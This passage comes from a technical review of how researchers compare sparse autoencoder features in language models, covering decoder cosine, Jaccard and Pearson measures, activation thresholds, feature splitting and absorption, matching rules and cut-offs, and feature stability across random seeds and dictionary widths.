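His case studies also show how much weak firing a calibrated threshold can keep. In Gemma 2 9B, the ordinary SAE had one feature for "cookies" in both senses of the word. With the penalty, the SAE had a feature for food and others for web tracking. The original feature had a phi of 0.741 with the food feature and 0.875 with one of the web features. Two features that both correlate so strongly with a third must also correlate with each other, by at least

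$$0.741 \times 0.875 - \sqrt{(1-0.741^2)(1-0.875^2)} \approx 0.32$$

The food and web features must therefore fire together fairly often, although their descriptions distinguish the two senses. The web feature is described as weaker for food, so it probably fires weakly on edible cookies too, and a higher threshold would separate the two features more clearly.

### Same token or same block?

A researcher must also choose the counting window, the stretch of text within which two firings count as joint. Clarke and colleagues, Balcells and colleagues, and Levinson all use a single token. Li and colleagues use blocks of 256 tokens, with at most four blocks from each of 50,000 documents.

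A wider window raises firing rates, and with them the overlap to expect by chance. If a feature fires independently on a share $p$ of tokens, the share of blocks with at least one firing is

$$1-(1-p)^{256}$$

The SAE in Li and colleagues' study has about 16,000 features, of which 41 are active on an average token, so an average feature fires on 0.25 per cent of tokens. If its firings were spread evenly, it would fire in 47 per cent of blocks, and two independent features would have an expected Jaccard overlap of 0.31, compared with about 0.001 for single tokens. Real features fire in bursts, which lowers the block figures. If a feature fired ten times in every block where it fired at all, it would fire in only 6 per cent of blocks, and the expected overlap would be 0.03.

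The window also makes the activation threshold more important, because a single false positive marks a whole block. A feature with false positives on one token in 1,000 would wrongly mark up to 23 per cent of blocks. A threshold above zero is therefore more useful for blocks than for single tokens, though Li and colleagues don't give this as their reason for choosing a threshold of 1.

Neuroscientists also have to choose a time window when they correlate neurons' spike counts. *Measuring and interpreting neuronal correlations* (Cohen and Kohn, 2011) explains that these correlations tend to be smaller in short windows. A Jaccard score or correlation between features should always be reported with its window, because single-token scores measure whether features activate on the same token, while block scores measure whether they activate in the same block of text.

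### Checking sensitivity to the threshold

Most sensitivity checks in this literature vary the score cut-off, including those in Peng and colleagues and in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which compares SAEs trained from different random starting values. Balcells and colleagues call the choice of activation threshold crucial, but use the 20 per cent rule throughout. Li and colleagues, Clarke and colleagues, Nagaraj and colleagues and Levinson also use a single rule for their main comparisons of pairs. Mendoza-Smith repeated his Jaccard analysis counting only positive activations as firing, and again counting only negative ones, but the positive rule gave exactly the same result as counting any nonzero value. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* varies the activation threshold, but measures how many features remain and how interpretable they are,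 not their similarity to each other.

A published test of how the activation threshold affects similarity between features seems to be missing. Running one for a particular set of pairs is not difficult:

1. Choose the pairs in advance. Include some that score well above the cut-off, some close to it and some at random, so that the test does not cover only pairs that one threshold favoured.
2. Set the thresholds at 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the 99th percentile of each feature's positive activations. Calculate the percentiles once, and use the same text and counting window throughout.
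3. At each threshold, record the firing counts, joint firings, Jaccard, phi, necessity and sufficiency. Recalculate the chance level of Jaccard too, because the firing rates have changed. Ignore pairs with too few joint firings to give a stable score.
4. Recalculate Pearson with activations below the threshold set to zero. If Jaccard changes a lot and Pearson doesn't, the weak activations are probably responsible.
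5. Count how many pairs cross the score cut-off, and how many features get a different best match. These changes matter more than the average change in score.
6. For pairs that cross the cut-off, read examples of the weak activations that dropped out. If they fit the feature's meaning, use the lower threshold. If they look unrelated, use the higher one.
7. Repeat the comparison on new text with the chosen threshold, and report the range of scores from the first test next to the result.

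## When do the three measures agree, and what does a disagreement mean?

Suvorikova and colleagues proved in November 2026 that decoder cosine and the uncentred correlation of activations place no limit on each other. Either can be 1 while the other is 0, even if the SAE reconstructs every activation vector perfectly.

Their first construction has a cosine of 1 and a correlation of 0. Every activation vector is $x = zg$, where $g$ is a fixed unit vector and the strength $z$ varies from token to token. Two features share the decoder direction $g$. One has activation $z$ when $z$ is at most 2, the other has activation $z$ when $z$ is above 2, and each is otherwise zero. One of them always reconstructs the vector exactly, but they never fire together.

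The second construction has a cosine of 0 and a correlation of 1. The activation vectors are $x = z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are orthogonal. One feature has the decoder direction $g_1$ and the other $g_2$, and both have activation $z$ on every token. Jaccard overlap depends only on which tokens each feature is active on, so it is 0 in the first construction and 1 in the second.

An SAE trained for sparsity would probably learn neither arrangement. In the first, one feature could replace both, leaving the other free to represent something else. In the second, one feature pointing along $g_1 + g_2$ could replace the pair and lower the total activation on each token from $2z$ to about $1.4z$. So the proof shows that the scores can disagree, but how often they do in trained dictionaries has to be measured.

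### When two features interact

The size of the reconstruction depends on both scores at once. Call the average squared length of a feature's contribution its energy. If all decoder directions have length 1, the energy of all the contributions together is

$$E\Big\lVert \sum_j f_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_j E[f_j^2] + 2\sum_{j<k} E[f_j f_k]\,(d_j \cdot d_k)$$

where $E$ is the average over tokens. The first sum contains each feature's own energy. The second contains a cross term for each pair, which is zero if the features never fire together and also zero if their directions are at right angles. Two features therefore interact here only if they fire together and their directions at least partly align or oppose each other.

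Suppose features A and B from the sample of 1,000 tokens have a decoder cosine of 0.5. Their separate energies are 0.154 and 0.151, and their cross term is $2 \times 0.1505 \times 0.5 = 0.151$, which raises their combined energy by about 49 per cent. If C and D have the same cosine, the increase is only 10 per cent, because one is weak wherever the other is strong. For a positive cosine, the percentage increase is at most the product of the cosine and the uncentred correlation.

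Two features in the same dictionary are largely redundant if they have both high decoder cosine similarity and high Pearson correlation. Their decoder vectors point in almost the same direction and their activations rise and fall together, so a single feature could replace them with little loss. Training for sparsity should therefore make such pairs rare within a dictionary, but they can be common between two dictionaries.

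### How closely the scores agree in trained dictionaries

We also have reason to expect related features to have similar directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress records of which words occur in passages of internet text. The networks arranged words according to how they occur together, which made some of the interference between overlapping directions useful. For example, if the directions for "beach" and "sand" overlap, a passage about a beach will also look slightly as if it mentions sand, and it often does. The usual account of superposition assumes that concepts are rare and uncorrelated, so it treats any overlap as interference that the model should minimise.

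Li and colleagues looked for this kind of agreement in an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, after clustering its features by how often they fired in the same block of 256 tokens. Two clusters separated code and mathematics from English text. With three clusters, the English part split mainly into short messages and dialogue in one cluster and long scientific papers in another.

They then clustered the same features by decoder cosine, without using any activations, and measured how well a feature's cluster in one division predicted its cluster in the other. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's joint-firing cluster from its decoder direction. Of the five yes/no measures they tried, including Jaccard, phi gave the closest match with the directions in both tests, although all five produced a cluster for code and mathematics. With phi, the match between the two divisions was 954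 standard deviations above the result for shuffled labels, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions.

These figures leave almost no doubt that a link exists, but they don't measure its strength. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs. If we treat the pairs as independent, a correlation of 0.01 between cosine and phi would be 116 standard deviations from zero, yet cosine would explain only 0.01 per cent of the variation in phi. The clusters are also coarse. With two clusters of equal size, even a perfect match between the two divisions would narrow a feature's possible partners only from about 16,000 to about 8,000.

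Single pairs are also hard to predict because related pairs are rare. Suppose that one pair in 10,000 often fires together, and that half of these pairs pass a cosine cut-off but only one in 1,000 of the others do. A pair that often fires together is then 500 times as likely to pass as one that doesn't, but about 95 per cent of the pairs that pass would still not often fire together.

Li and colleagues also looked at pairs, comparing phi between each feature and its nearest neighbours by decoder cosine with phi between the feature and randomly chosen partners. Closer neighbours had a higher phi at layer 12, but the difference was smaller at layer 0. Many features in early layers respond to a single token, so perhaps features for similar words have similar directions there without often activating in the same passages.

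Leask and colleagues found a much tighter link when they compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the $R^2$ between cosine and activation similarity was 0.87, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.93. They used this result to justify matching features by decoder cosine, which takes less computation.

Even here, predictions of activation similarity from cosine are typically off by about 36 per cent of activation similarity's standard deviation. The result also applies only to cosines above 0.5. In the larger SAE, a feature for "make sure" had cosines of only around 0.3 with its nearest neighbours in the smaller one, and 657 of the 1,536 features had no close counterpart there.

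This result also may not apply to pairs within a single dictionary. Two dictionaries for the same layer often contain near-copies of the same feature, which score close to 1 on both measures. One pair in this study had a cosine of 0.99 and fired strongly on the same inputs. A single dictionary should contain few such copies, so a high cosine there more often comes from two narrow features that split a broader concept and fire on different tokens. This is consistent with the positive link that Li and colleagues found within one dictionary, because two such features can fire in the same block of text without firing on the same token.

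### Similar directions, little overlap

Feature splitting produces high cosines and low overlap even in its simplest form. Suppose a broad feature is equally strong wherever it fires, and a larger dictionary replaces it with four narrow features. Each narrow feature fires on a different quarter of the broad feature's tokens, with the same strength and decoder direction. The broad feature then has a cosine of 1 with each narrow one, but an uncentred correlation of 0.5 and a Jaccard overlap of 0.25. Any two narrow features have a cosine of 1 and an overlap of 0.

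In practice the narrow features also differ in direction, since otherwise splitting would not improve the reconstruction. If the four narrow features have pairwise cosines of 0.5 and the broad feature points along their average, the broad feature has a cosine of 0.79 with each of them. A cut-off of 0.7 would then connect the broad feature to every narrow one without connecting the narrow ones to each other.

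*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses this pattern to test for splitting. It counts the features in one dictionary that match more than one feature in another, with a match defined as a cosine above 0.5. The dictionaries come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a component's output from its input. Transcoder features had multiple matches more often than the parts found by a method that decomposes the model's weights, and cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7 gave similar results.

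Multiple matches don't prove that a feature has split, because several features can share part of their direction without having split from anything. Activations are needed as well. If a broad feature has split, each narrow feature should fire almost only where the broad one does, and together they should cover most of its tokens. Levinson similarly argues that, in his SAEs, a feature that has split should fire together with several distinct features, whereas one that has only become more specialised would have a single counterpart.

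A clean split does not prove that the narrow features represent separate concepts. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a data distribution on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features has a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two features. An SAE can therefore lower its training loss by dividing a concept arbitrarily. Causal evidence is needed to show whether the parts have different roles in the model.

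Feature absorption can also give two features similar directions and no overlap, and it does so by moving the scores in opposite ways. Suppose that a specific concept occurs on a quarter of the tokens where a general concept occurs, and that the two have equal strength and directions at right angles. The review describes a gradual transfer in which the specific feature's decoder direction takes over more and more of the general feature's contribution on the shared tokens. The reconstruction stays the same and the sparsity penalty falls. For the general and specific features of this one dictionary, the scores would be:

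| Share of the contribution taken over | Decoder cosine | Uncentred correlation | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Half | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| All | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

As absorption proceeds, the cosine rises and the correlation falls. With an activation threshold of zero, Jaccard doesn't change until the general feature stops firing completely on the shared tokens, so it would miss partial absorption.

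Absorption produces a different pattern when the two features come from different dictionaries. Suvorikova and colleagues model one SAE that keeps the general and specific concepts separate and another in which absorption is complete. The specific feature in the first and the absorbing feature in the second fire on the same tokens with proportional strength, so their Jaccard overlap and uncentred correlation are both 1. With the strengths above, their decoder cosine is 0.71, because the absorbing feature's direction also includes the general concept.

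Real absorbing features can have much lower cosines. Researchers usually measure absorption against a linear probe, a direction trained to detect a concept such as "starts with S". According to the review, the feature that absorbs this concept on the word "short" has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe. That is higher than expected for two random directions, but far below any usual cut-off.

Absorption can also involve many features at once. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines 7,067 absorbing features in 31 SAEs. None was nested inside the general feature, and in 99.99 per cent of cases neither feature was nested inside the other. This is expected, since an absorbing feature fires on tokens where the general one does not. Each absorbing feature accounted for only about 1 per cent of the tokens that the general feature missed, so a search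 for the single feature most closely related to the general one would find little of the absorption. It is better to collect the tokens that the general feature misses and count which other features fire on them.

A token missed by the general feature is not enough on its own to show absorption. Across SAEs, the absorption rate correlated at 0.95 with how often another feature for the same letter fired on a missed token, but at only 0.15 with how often the general feature missed a token.

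Whether related features have similar decoder directions or overlapping activations may also depend on the dictionary's width. Peng and colleagues predict that a small SAE learns one feature for a whole family of concepts, a medium one learns a feature for each combination of the general concept with a specific one, and a large enough one learns the general and specific concepts separately. If the underlying directions are at right angles and equally strong, two features from the medium SAE would have a decoder cosine of 0.5 but never fire together. In the large SAE, a general feature and a specific one would have a cosine of 0, but the general one would fire whenever the specific one did.

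This last stage is still mainly a theoretical prediction. In the SAEs the review covers, absorption became more common as dictionaries grew, with average rates up to about 0.35. If Peng and colleagues are right, those dictionaries were still in the middle stage.

### The number-word case

Clarke and colleagues found a possible case of absorption at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b. A cluster of features that often fired together responded to the number words "two" to "ten", but not to "one" or to digits. To find out what was missing, they trained a linear probe to detect the number words "one" to "ten" and looked for the features whose directions were most similar to the probe's. The ten most similar features included some from the cluster, but the most similar was a feature outside it that fired most strongly on "one" and very rarely together with the other number-word features.

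Clarke and colleagues suggest that absorption may be responsible. A simpler explanation is that "one" and "two" are different tokens, so we should not expect a feature for either word to fire on the other. "One" also has uses that are not about counting, as in "one of the best". Testing for absorption would mean finding a general feature for number words, then checking that it does not fire on "one" and that the "one" feature contributes the general feature's direction there.

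The cosines in this example compare each feature with the probe, not with another feature. If two features each have a cosine of 0.6 with a probe, their cosine with each other can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. Similarity to the same probe is therefore weaker evidence that two features are related than a high cosine between them.

### High overlap, different directions

Features that fire together but have very different directions may each contribute part of a meaning. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, Clarke and colleagues found a feature that seems to distinguish singular from plural in words such as "German" and "Germans". It fires together with features for particular nationalities. Number and nationality are different pieces of information, so their directions need not be similar.

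How often this happens depends partly on the SAE. The "some of" and "all of" features, which combine to represent quantities in between, come from an SAE with about 80 active features per token. In a sparser SAE with 22, Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster, but the quantities were more clearly separated and the features seemed to combine less.

An SAE can also merge the parts into one feature. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, such as "blue" and "square", and use two of them for each coloured shape. A larger one might learn nine, including "blue square", and use only one. If all nine combinations are equally common and the directions of colours and shapes are at right angles, the scores are:

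| Pair | Decoder cosine | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue" and "square", both in the small SAE | 0 | 0.20 |
| "Blue" in the small SAE and "blue square" in the large one | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| "Blue square" and "blue circle", both in the large SAE | 0.50 | 0 |

The last two rows look like feature splitting, with "blue" dividing into three narrower features, except that "blue square" is equally close to "square" in the small SAE. Leask and colleagues found real features in larger SAEs that were close to several features in a smaller one.

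They also trained a small SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features, to break each direction into more basic parts. A feature for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Jaccard similarity would be very low for all of these relations, because text about Einstein is a tiny share of the text about scientists or famous people. The parts explained only about 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, so many features may contain something this method did not capture.

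Decoder cosines within a single dictionary may not reveal that an SAE has merged concepts. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained a model with a two-dimensional activation vector on data with two pairs of concepts. Each example contained one concept from each pair. The model stored each pair as two opposite directions, with the two pairs at right angles to each other. The SAEs mostly learned the four combinations of concepts, whose directions form the same cross rotated by 45 degrees. The cosines between the four directions are the same in both cases, and adding a penalty on cosines to the training loss did not help the SAEs learn the individual concepts. Many SAEs still learned combinations when 75 per cent of the examples contained only one concept. Larger models have more dimensions, so they need not have this exact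 symmetry.

Nested concepts are another source of overlap without similar directions. A specific feature may fire only where a general one does, giving a necessity of 1, while its direction contains only what is special about the specific concept. However, *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that a necessity of 1 can also be meaningless. In one example, a feature for time expressions such as "today" and "morning" fired wherever three other features did. Two of them were special cases of the time feature, but the third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time feature happened to be weakly active. Many specific features also fired only where a dense feature did, and that feature fired on 20 per cent of tokens and had no clear meaning.

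To filter out such pairs, Cao and colleagues train a linear probe to separate tokens on which the specific feature fires from all other tokens. They then compute the probe's cosine similarity with each feature's decoder direction and use the lower value as the pair's score. The pair of politics and time features scored low, while the two special cases scored high.

This works better than comparing the two decoder directions with each other. Suppose the general and specific features are equally strong and their directions are at right angles. The cosine between them is 0, which would wrongly suggest that the features are unrelated. But both features contribute to the activation vector wherever the specific one fires, so the probe should point roughly along the sum of their directions and have a cosine of about 0.71 with each.

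Decoder directions can also differ because the features come from different layers. Droste and colleagues found that 88 per cent of the strong causal links they identified into a layer of Pythia-160M involved only decoder cosines below 0.7.

### One concept in images and text

A concept can even have two directions at the same place in one model. Vision-language models such as CLIP represent images and text as vectors in a shared space, and researchers have often assumed that a concept has the same direction for both. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, tested this by training one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors. They ran both on captioned photographs and correlated each image feature's activations with each text feature's.

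Feature pairs with a higher Pearson correlation tended to have more similar decoder directions, so the two measures agreed to some extent. But even when the correlation was 0.8 or more, the directions were usually quite different. This held for all four models tested.

Lee and colleagues then repeated the comparison without using correlation to choose the pairs. For each of 65 categories that people had labelled in the photographs, they found the image feature and the text feature that best identified it. The average cosine between the two features was about 0.49. Training noise doesn't seem to explain why the cosine wasn't higher, because features from separately trained SAEs for the same medium were closer to each other than image features were to text features.

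A cosine of 0.49 may still overstate the difference between the concepts themselves. In these models, image and text vectors occupy separate regions, so the features for each medium may share a component unrelated to any particular concept. Subtracting each medium's average decoder direction before computing the cosines would show how much of the gap this explains.

How much two features' activations overlap depends on what counts as one input. An SAE trained on images and text often learns separate image and text features for the same concept. These features almost never overlap if images and captions are separate inputs, but they can overlap heavily if an image and its caption count as one input.

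Correlation was also useful in practice. When Lee and colleagues matched the features of their two SAEs by correlation, without changing the directions, the right caption ranked first for 16 per cent of images. The figure was 6 per cent with one SAE trained on both media, and about zero with the two SAEs before matching. Requiring a high decoder cosine would have rejected many of the matches behind this improvement.

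### The same tokens at different strengths

C and D have a Jaccard overlap of 1 but a Pearson correlation of only 0.19, and decoder cosine helps explain such a pair. If C and D have the same direction $d$, together they add $5.5d$ to the reconstruction on each of the ten tokens. The SAE is then splitting a constant contribution between two features, and the difference between them doesn't affect the output. If their directions are at right angles, their total contribution on five of the tokens has a cosine of only 0.2 with their total contribution on the other five. The features then distinguish two kinds of token by their relative strength, as the "some of" and "all of" features do.

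A and B show the opposite disagreement, a low Jaccard overlap and a high Pearson correlation, because of their weak activations. A few extreme values can produce the same pattern.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

In the table below, "overlap" means that two features fire on the same token. Many of the patterns have more than one possible cause, and the last column gives a check to distinguish between the causes.

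| Pattern | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High cosine, and one feature fires mostly inside the other | Splitting; merging of two concepts into one feature | Look for other close relatives of each feature. A broad feature that has split has several narrow relatives that divide up its tokens. A merged feature has several broad relatives. |
| High cosine, no overlap | Two parts of a split feature; absorption; a feature that almost never fires | Check both firing rates, then read the tokens where only one feature fires. Absorption is likely if they also fit the description of the silent feature. |
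| Cosine near −1, no overlap | Antipodal pair | Check that the encoder cosine is also near −1. |
| Low cosine, high overlap in both directions | Two parts of one meaning; an ambiguous word | Read examples where both fire and where only one does. |
| Low cosine, high necessity, low sufficiency | Nested concepts; a dense feature; weak false positives | Check the general feature's firing rate, raise the activation threshold, and compare both directions with a probe for the specific feature. |
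| Low cosine, high correlation, different dictionaries | Absorption in one dictionary; different layers; different media | For absorption, check whether the rest of the absorbing feature's direction matches a more general feature. For layers or media, compare with the cosines of known counterparts. |
| High Jaccard, low Pearson | One feature is strong where the other is weak; a few extreme values | Compute the correlation on the shared tokens only, with and without the strongest ones. |
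| Low Jaccard, high Pearson | Weak false positives; a few extreme values | Raise the activation threshold, and recompute Pearson without the strongest tokens. |

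## Which measure should decide whether two dictionaries share a feature?

Decoder cosine is the natural first choice for two dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model, because it takes little compute and doesn't depend on a sample of text. For dictionaries from different models, researchers have to compare activations, and Pearson correlation is usually safer than Jaccard overlap because weak activations affect it less. The number of shared features also depends on the score cut-off, the baseline and how researchers pair the features.

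| The dictionaries differ in | Decoder cosine | Jaccard and Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Works | Work |
| Width | Works, but a feature may have several close counterparts | Work, but a narrow feature scores low against a broad one |
| SAE design | Works unless the design restricts the decoder directions | Work, but Jaccard depends on which weak activations each design sets to zero |
| Underlying model | Does not work directly | Work if both models process the same inputs |

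Comparing activations also requires a common unit of text. Nagaraj and colleagues used the same tokenizer for Mamba and Pythia, so they could compare the models token by token. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. Models with different tokenizers need a larger unit, such as a word or a document. Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, so they could compare features text by text.

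### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

Suppose that one dictionary has features for Saturday and Sunday, and another has features for weekends and football, with these decoder cosines:

| | Weekend | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Sunday | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature with the most similar feature in the other dictionary, so several features can have the same match. One-to-one matching uses each feature at most once. The usual method is the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. Peng and colleagues instead discard all pairs below the cut-off and find the largest possible set of one-to-one pairs, which they call a maximum matching. They also use a stricter rule, exclusive matching, which counts a pair only if neither feature has another partner above the cut-off.

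With a cut-off of 0.7, the rules give different counts:

| Rule | Pairs | Features matched |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, from the first dictionary | Saturday–weekend, Sunday–weekend | 2 of 2 |
| Nearest neighbour, from the second dictionary | Weekend–Saturday; football–Saturday is too low | 1 of 2 |
| Hungarian algorithm | Sunday–weekend; Saturday–football is too low | 1 of 2 |
| Maximum matching | Either day with weekend | 1 of 2 |
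| Exclusive matching | None, because weekend has two partners | 0 of 2 |

The Hungarian algorithm maximizes total similarity, so it pairs Saturday with football because 0.6 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1, even though Saturday and weekend are the most similar pair in the table. A feature can therefore have a low score after Hungarian matching because its closest counterpart was matched to another feature.

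Nearest-neighbour matching is better for finding out whether another dictionary covers a feature, while one-to-one matching is better for counting the distinct features two dictionaries have in common. One-to-one matching can't match more features than the smaller dictionary contains, so between dictionaries of 768 and 98,304 features, it can match at most 0.8 per cent of the larger one.

For large dictionaries of equal width, nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching often give similar results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the two methods matched nearly the same features, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.978 between the matched sets. The methods differed more in the 64-feature SAEs of Suvorikova and colleagues, where the average uncentred correlation on stories about families was 0.62 for nearest neighbours and 0.57 for Hungarian pairs.

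### Where the cut-off of 0.7 comes from

Several studies count two features as matched if their decoder cosine is at least 0.7. Leask and colleagues gave this number a practical basis with SAE stitching, which moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one:

1. For each feature of the larger SAE, find its highest decoder cosine with any feature of the smaller SAE.
2. Add the feature to the smaller SAE and measure the change in reconstruction error.
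3. If the error falls, the smaller SAE lacked this information, and the feature is novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE probably now represents the same information twice.
4. Choose a cosine cut-off that separates the two groups reasonably well.
5. Add the novel features. For the rest, link features across the dictionaries wherever their cosine exceeds the cut-off, and swap each linked group as a whole.

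Leask and colleagues added each feature of a 1,536-feature SAE for GPT-2 Small to an SAE with 768 features. Features whose highest decoder cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error, while features above that threshold tended to increase it. They then moved in steps from 768 features to 12,288, and on average both adding the novel features and swapping the groups improved the reconstruction.

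The "make sure" feature illustrates what a novel feature adds. Its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosines of only about 0.3. On tokens where the feature fires, the smaller SAE's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

Stitching ties the cut-off to a measurable consequence, but the resulting value doesn't carry over to other models. Leask and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* nevertheless adopted 0.7 from Leask and colleagues. Peng and colleagues also reused 0.7, taking it from a study of random seeds and applying it to both decoder cosine and Pearson correlation in embedding models.

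A cut-off of 0.7 is also less strict than it may seem. If two features have a cosine of 0.7, one can reproduce at most 49 per cent of the other's contribution, measured by squared length. At 0.4, the figure is 16 per cent. A feature can also match several features that are unrelated to each other, because its squared cosines with directions at right angles to each other can add up to as much as 1. It can match two such features at a cut-off of 0.7 and six at 0.4, but only one at any cut-off above 0.71.

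### The same data with a different random seed

If SAEs recovered a fixed list of features from a model, two SAEs that differed only in their random starting values should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, then matched the features with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of features were shared, and 30 per cent for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

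Other studies with the same cut-off found more agreement:

| Source | Dictionaries | Matching rule | Features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | Hungarian, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 features | Hungarian, encoder and decoder | 30% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 Small, 16,384 features | Nearest neighbour, decoder | 75% on average |
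| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model, 512 features | Maximum matching, decoder | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model, 4,096 features | Maximum matching, decoder | 87% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model, 32,768 features | Maximum matching, decoder | 54% |

Width probably explains part of the variation. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement in wider dictionaries, and they required the encoder directions to match, which lowers the count further. SAE design also matters. In GPT-2 Small, 81 per cent of features in a ReLU SAE reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other training runs, compared with 52 per cent in a TopK SAE with a similar number of active features, but the ReLU SAE reconstructed the activations less well.

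Some features are much more likely than others to lack a counterpart. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, and about 35 per cent of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 58 per cent chance of being unmatched in each comparison, only about 1 per cent would be unmatched in all eight. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes the same split across 96 TopK SAEs, where 52 per cent of features almost always reappeared in the other runs and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. This unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

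The same work varied the cosine cut-off for several SAE designs. As the cut-off rose, the stable share fell and the unstable share rose in every design, but the ranking of the designs stayed largely the same. A finding that one design is more stable than another is therefore fairly robust to the choice of cut-off, but a claim that two dictionaries share 42 per cent of their features is meaningful only if the cut-off is given.

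As a demanding control, the researchers repeated the whole procedure, including SAE training, on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of cut-offs, while it remained large in the SAEs for the trained model. The stable features therefore depend on what the model learned and are not merely a product of SAE training.

Shared starting values can inflate agreement between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same random seed, and they suspect that this helped an earlier study match features between neighbouring layers. Agreement between Gemma Scope SAEs is therefore weaker evidence of a shared feature than agreement between independently trained SAEs.

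Two dictionaries can also contain the same information without having matching features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the unstable features of one SAE occupied a lower-dimensional part of the activation space than the stable ones, and this part was similar from seed to seed. The paper reproduced the effect with artificial data containing 80 concepts whose directions were spread over 32 dimensions and another 20 whose directions lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but the features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each training run learns a different one. Pairwise cosines can't detect this agreement, so it is worth comparing the spaces that groups of unmatched features span before concluding that a dictionary is missing something.

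### Persistence under cosine and Pearson

Peng and colleagues tested the idea that SAEs of increasing width recover more and more of one fixed set of concepts, starting with the most common. If so, many features of a small SAE should have counterparts in every larger one. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, and called a feature persistent if it had a match in each larger dictionary. For the SAEs with 4,096 features, that meant five successful matches:

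| Embedding model | Persistent by decoder cosine | Persistent by Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72.6% | 59.7% |
| Nemotron | 69.4% | 66.4% |

Both measures support the prediction, but the Pearson figures are lower, for at least two possible reasons. Correlating every pair of features over some 90 million texts would take a lot of computation, so Peng and colleagues used compressed activation records to find candidate pairs and computed exact correlations only for those. This search may have missed some matches. A cut-off of 0.7 also means something different for each measure. If a broad feature keeps its direction but loses more than about half of its squared activation to narrower features, its cosine with the original is still 1, but its correlation falls below 0.7.

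The SAE's sparsity affected the result about as much as the measure did. When Peng and colleagues retrained the small Gemini SAE with 128 active features per text instead of 32, persistence measured by cosine fell from 72.6 to 58.7 per cent. Changing the random seed barely affected persistence.

They also compared SAEs trained on different collections of text. Between 26 and 59 per cent of features had a match by decoder cosine, and 22 to 61 per cent had one by correlation. For decoder cosine, exclusive matching gave almost the same range as maximum matching, so few of the matched features had the same best match as another feature.

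The two measures can give similar percentages but select different features, and sometimes even the percentages are very different. In the 64-feature SAEs of Suvorikova and colleagues, only 1 per cent of features had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in an SAE with another seed, while 29 to 31 per cent had a counterpart by uncentred correlation, which tends to be high for features that fire as often as these do. When both measures are available, it is best to report how many features pass each cut-off and how many pass both.

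### Two counts that need a null

Decoder cosine can fail even within one activation space if an SAE's design restricts its decoder. Mendoza-Smith studied Expander SAEs, which save storage by giving each decoder direction only a few nonzero entries. In Pythia-70M, the activation vector has 512 entries, and the most restricted SAE allows only 7 nonzero entries per feature. If an ordinary SAE's direction is spread evenly over all 512 entries, its cosine with a restricted direction can't exceed $\sqrt{7/512}$, or about 0.12. With 200 nonzero entries per feature, the limit is 0.63. With a cut-off of 0.7, all such features would count as unmatched, even if they fired on exactly the same tokens.

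Mendoza-Smith counted a feature as novel if its best match had a Jaccard overlap below 0.1. In the most restricted SAE, 85 per cent of features were novel, compared with 97 per cent of random token sets. The paper's main text nevertheless describes the novelty score as far above this baseline.

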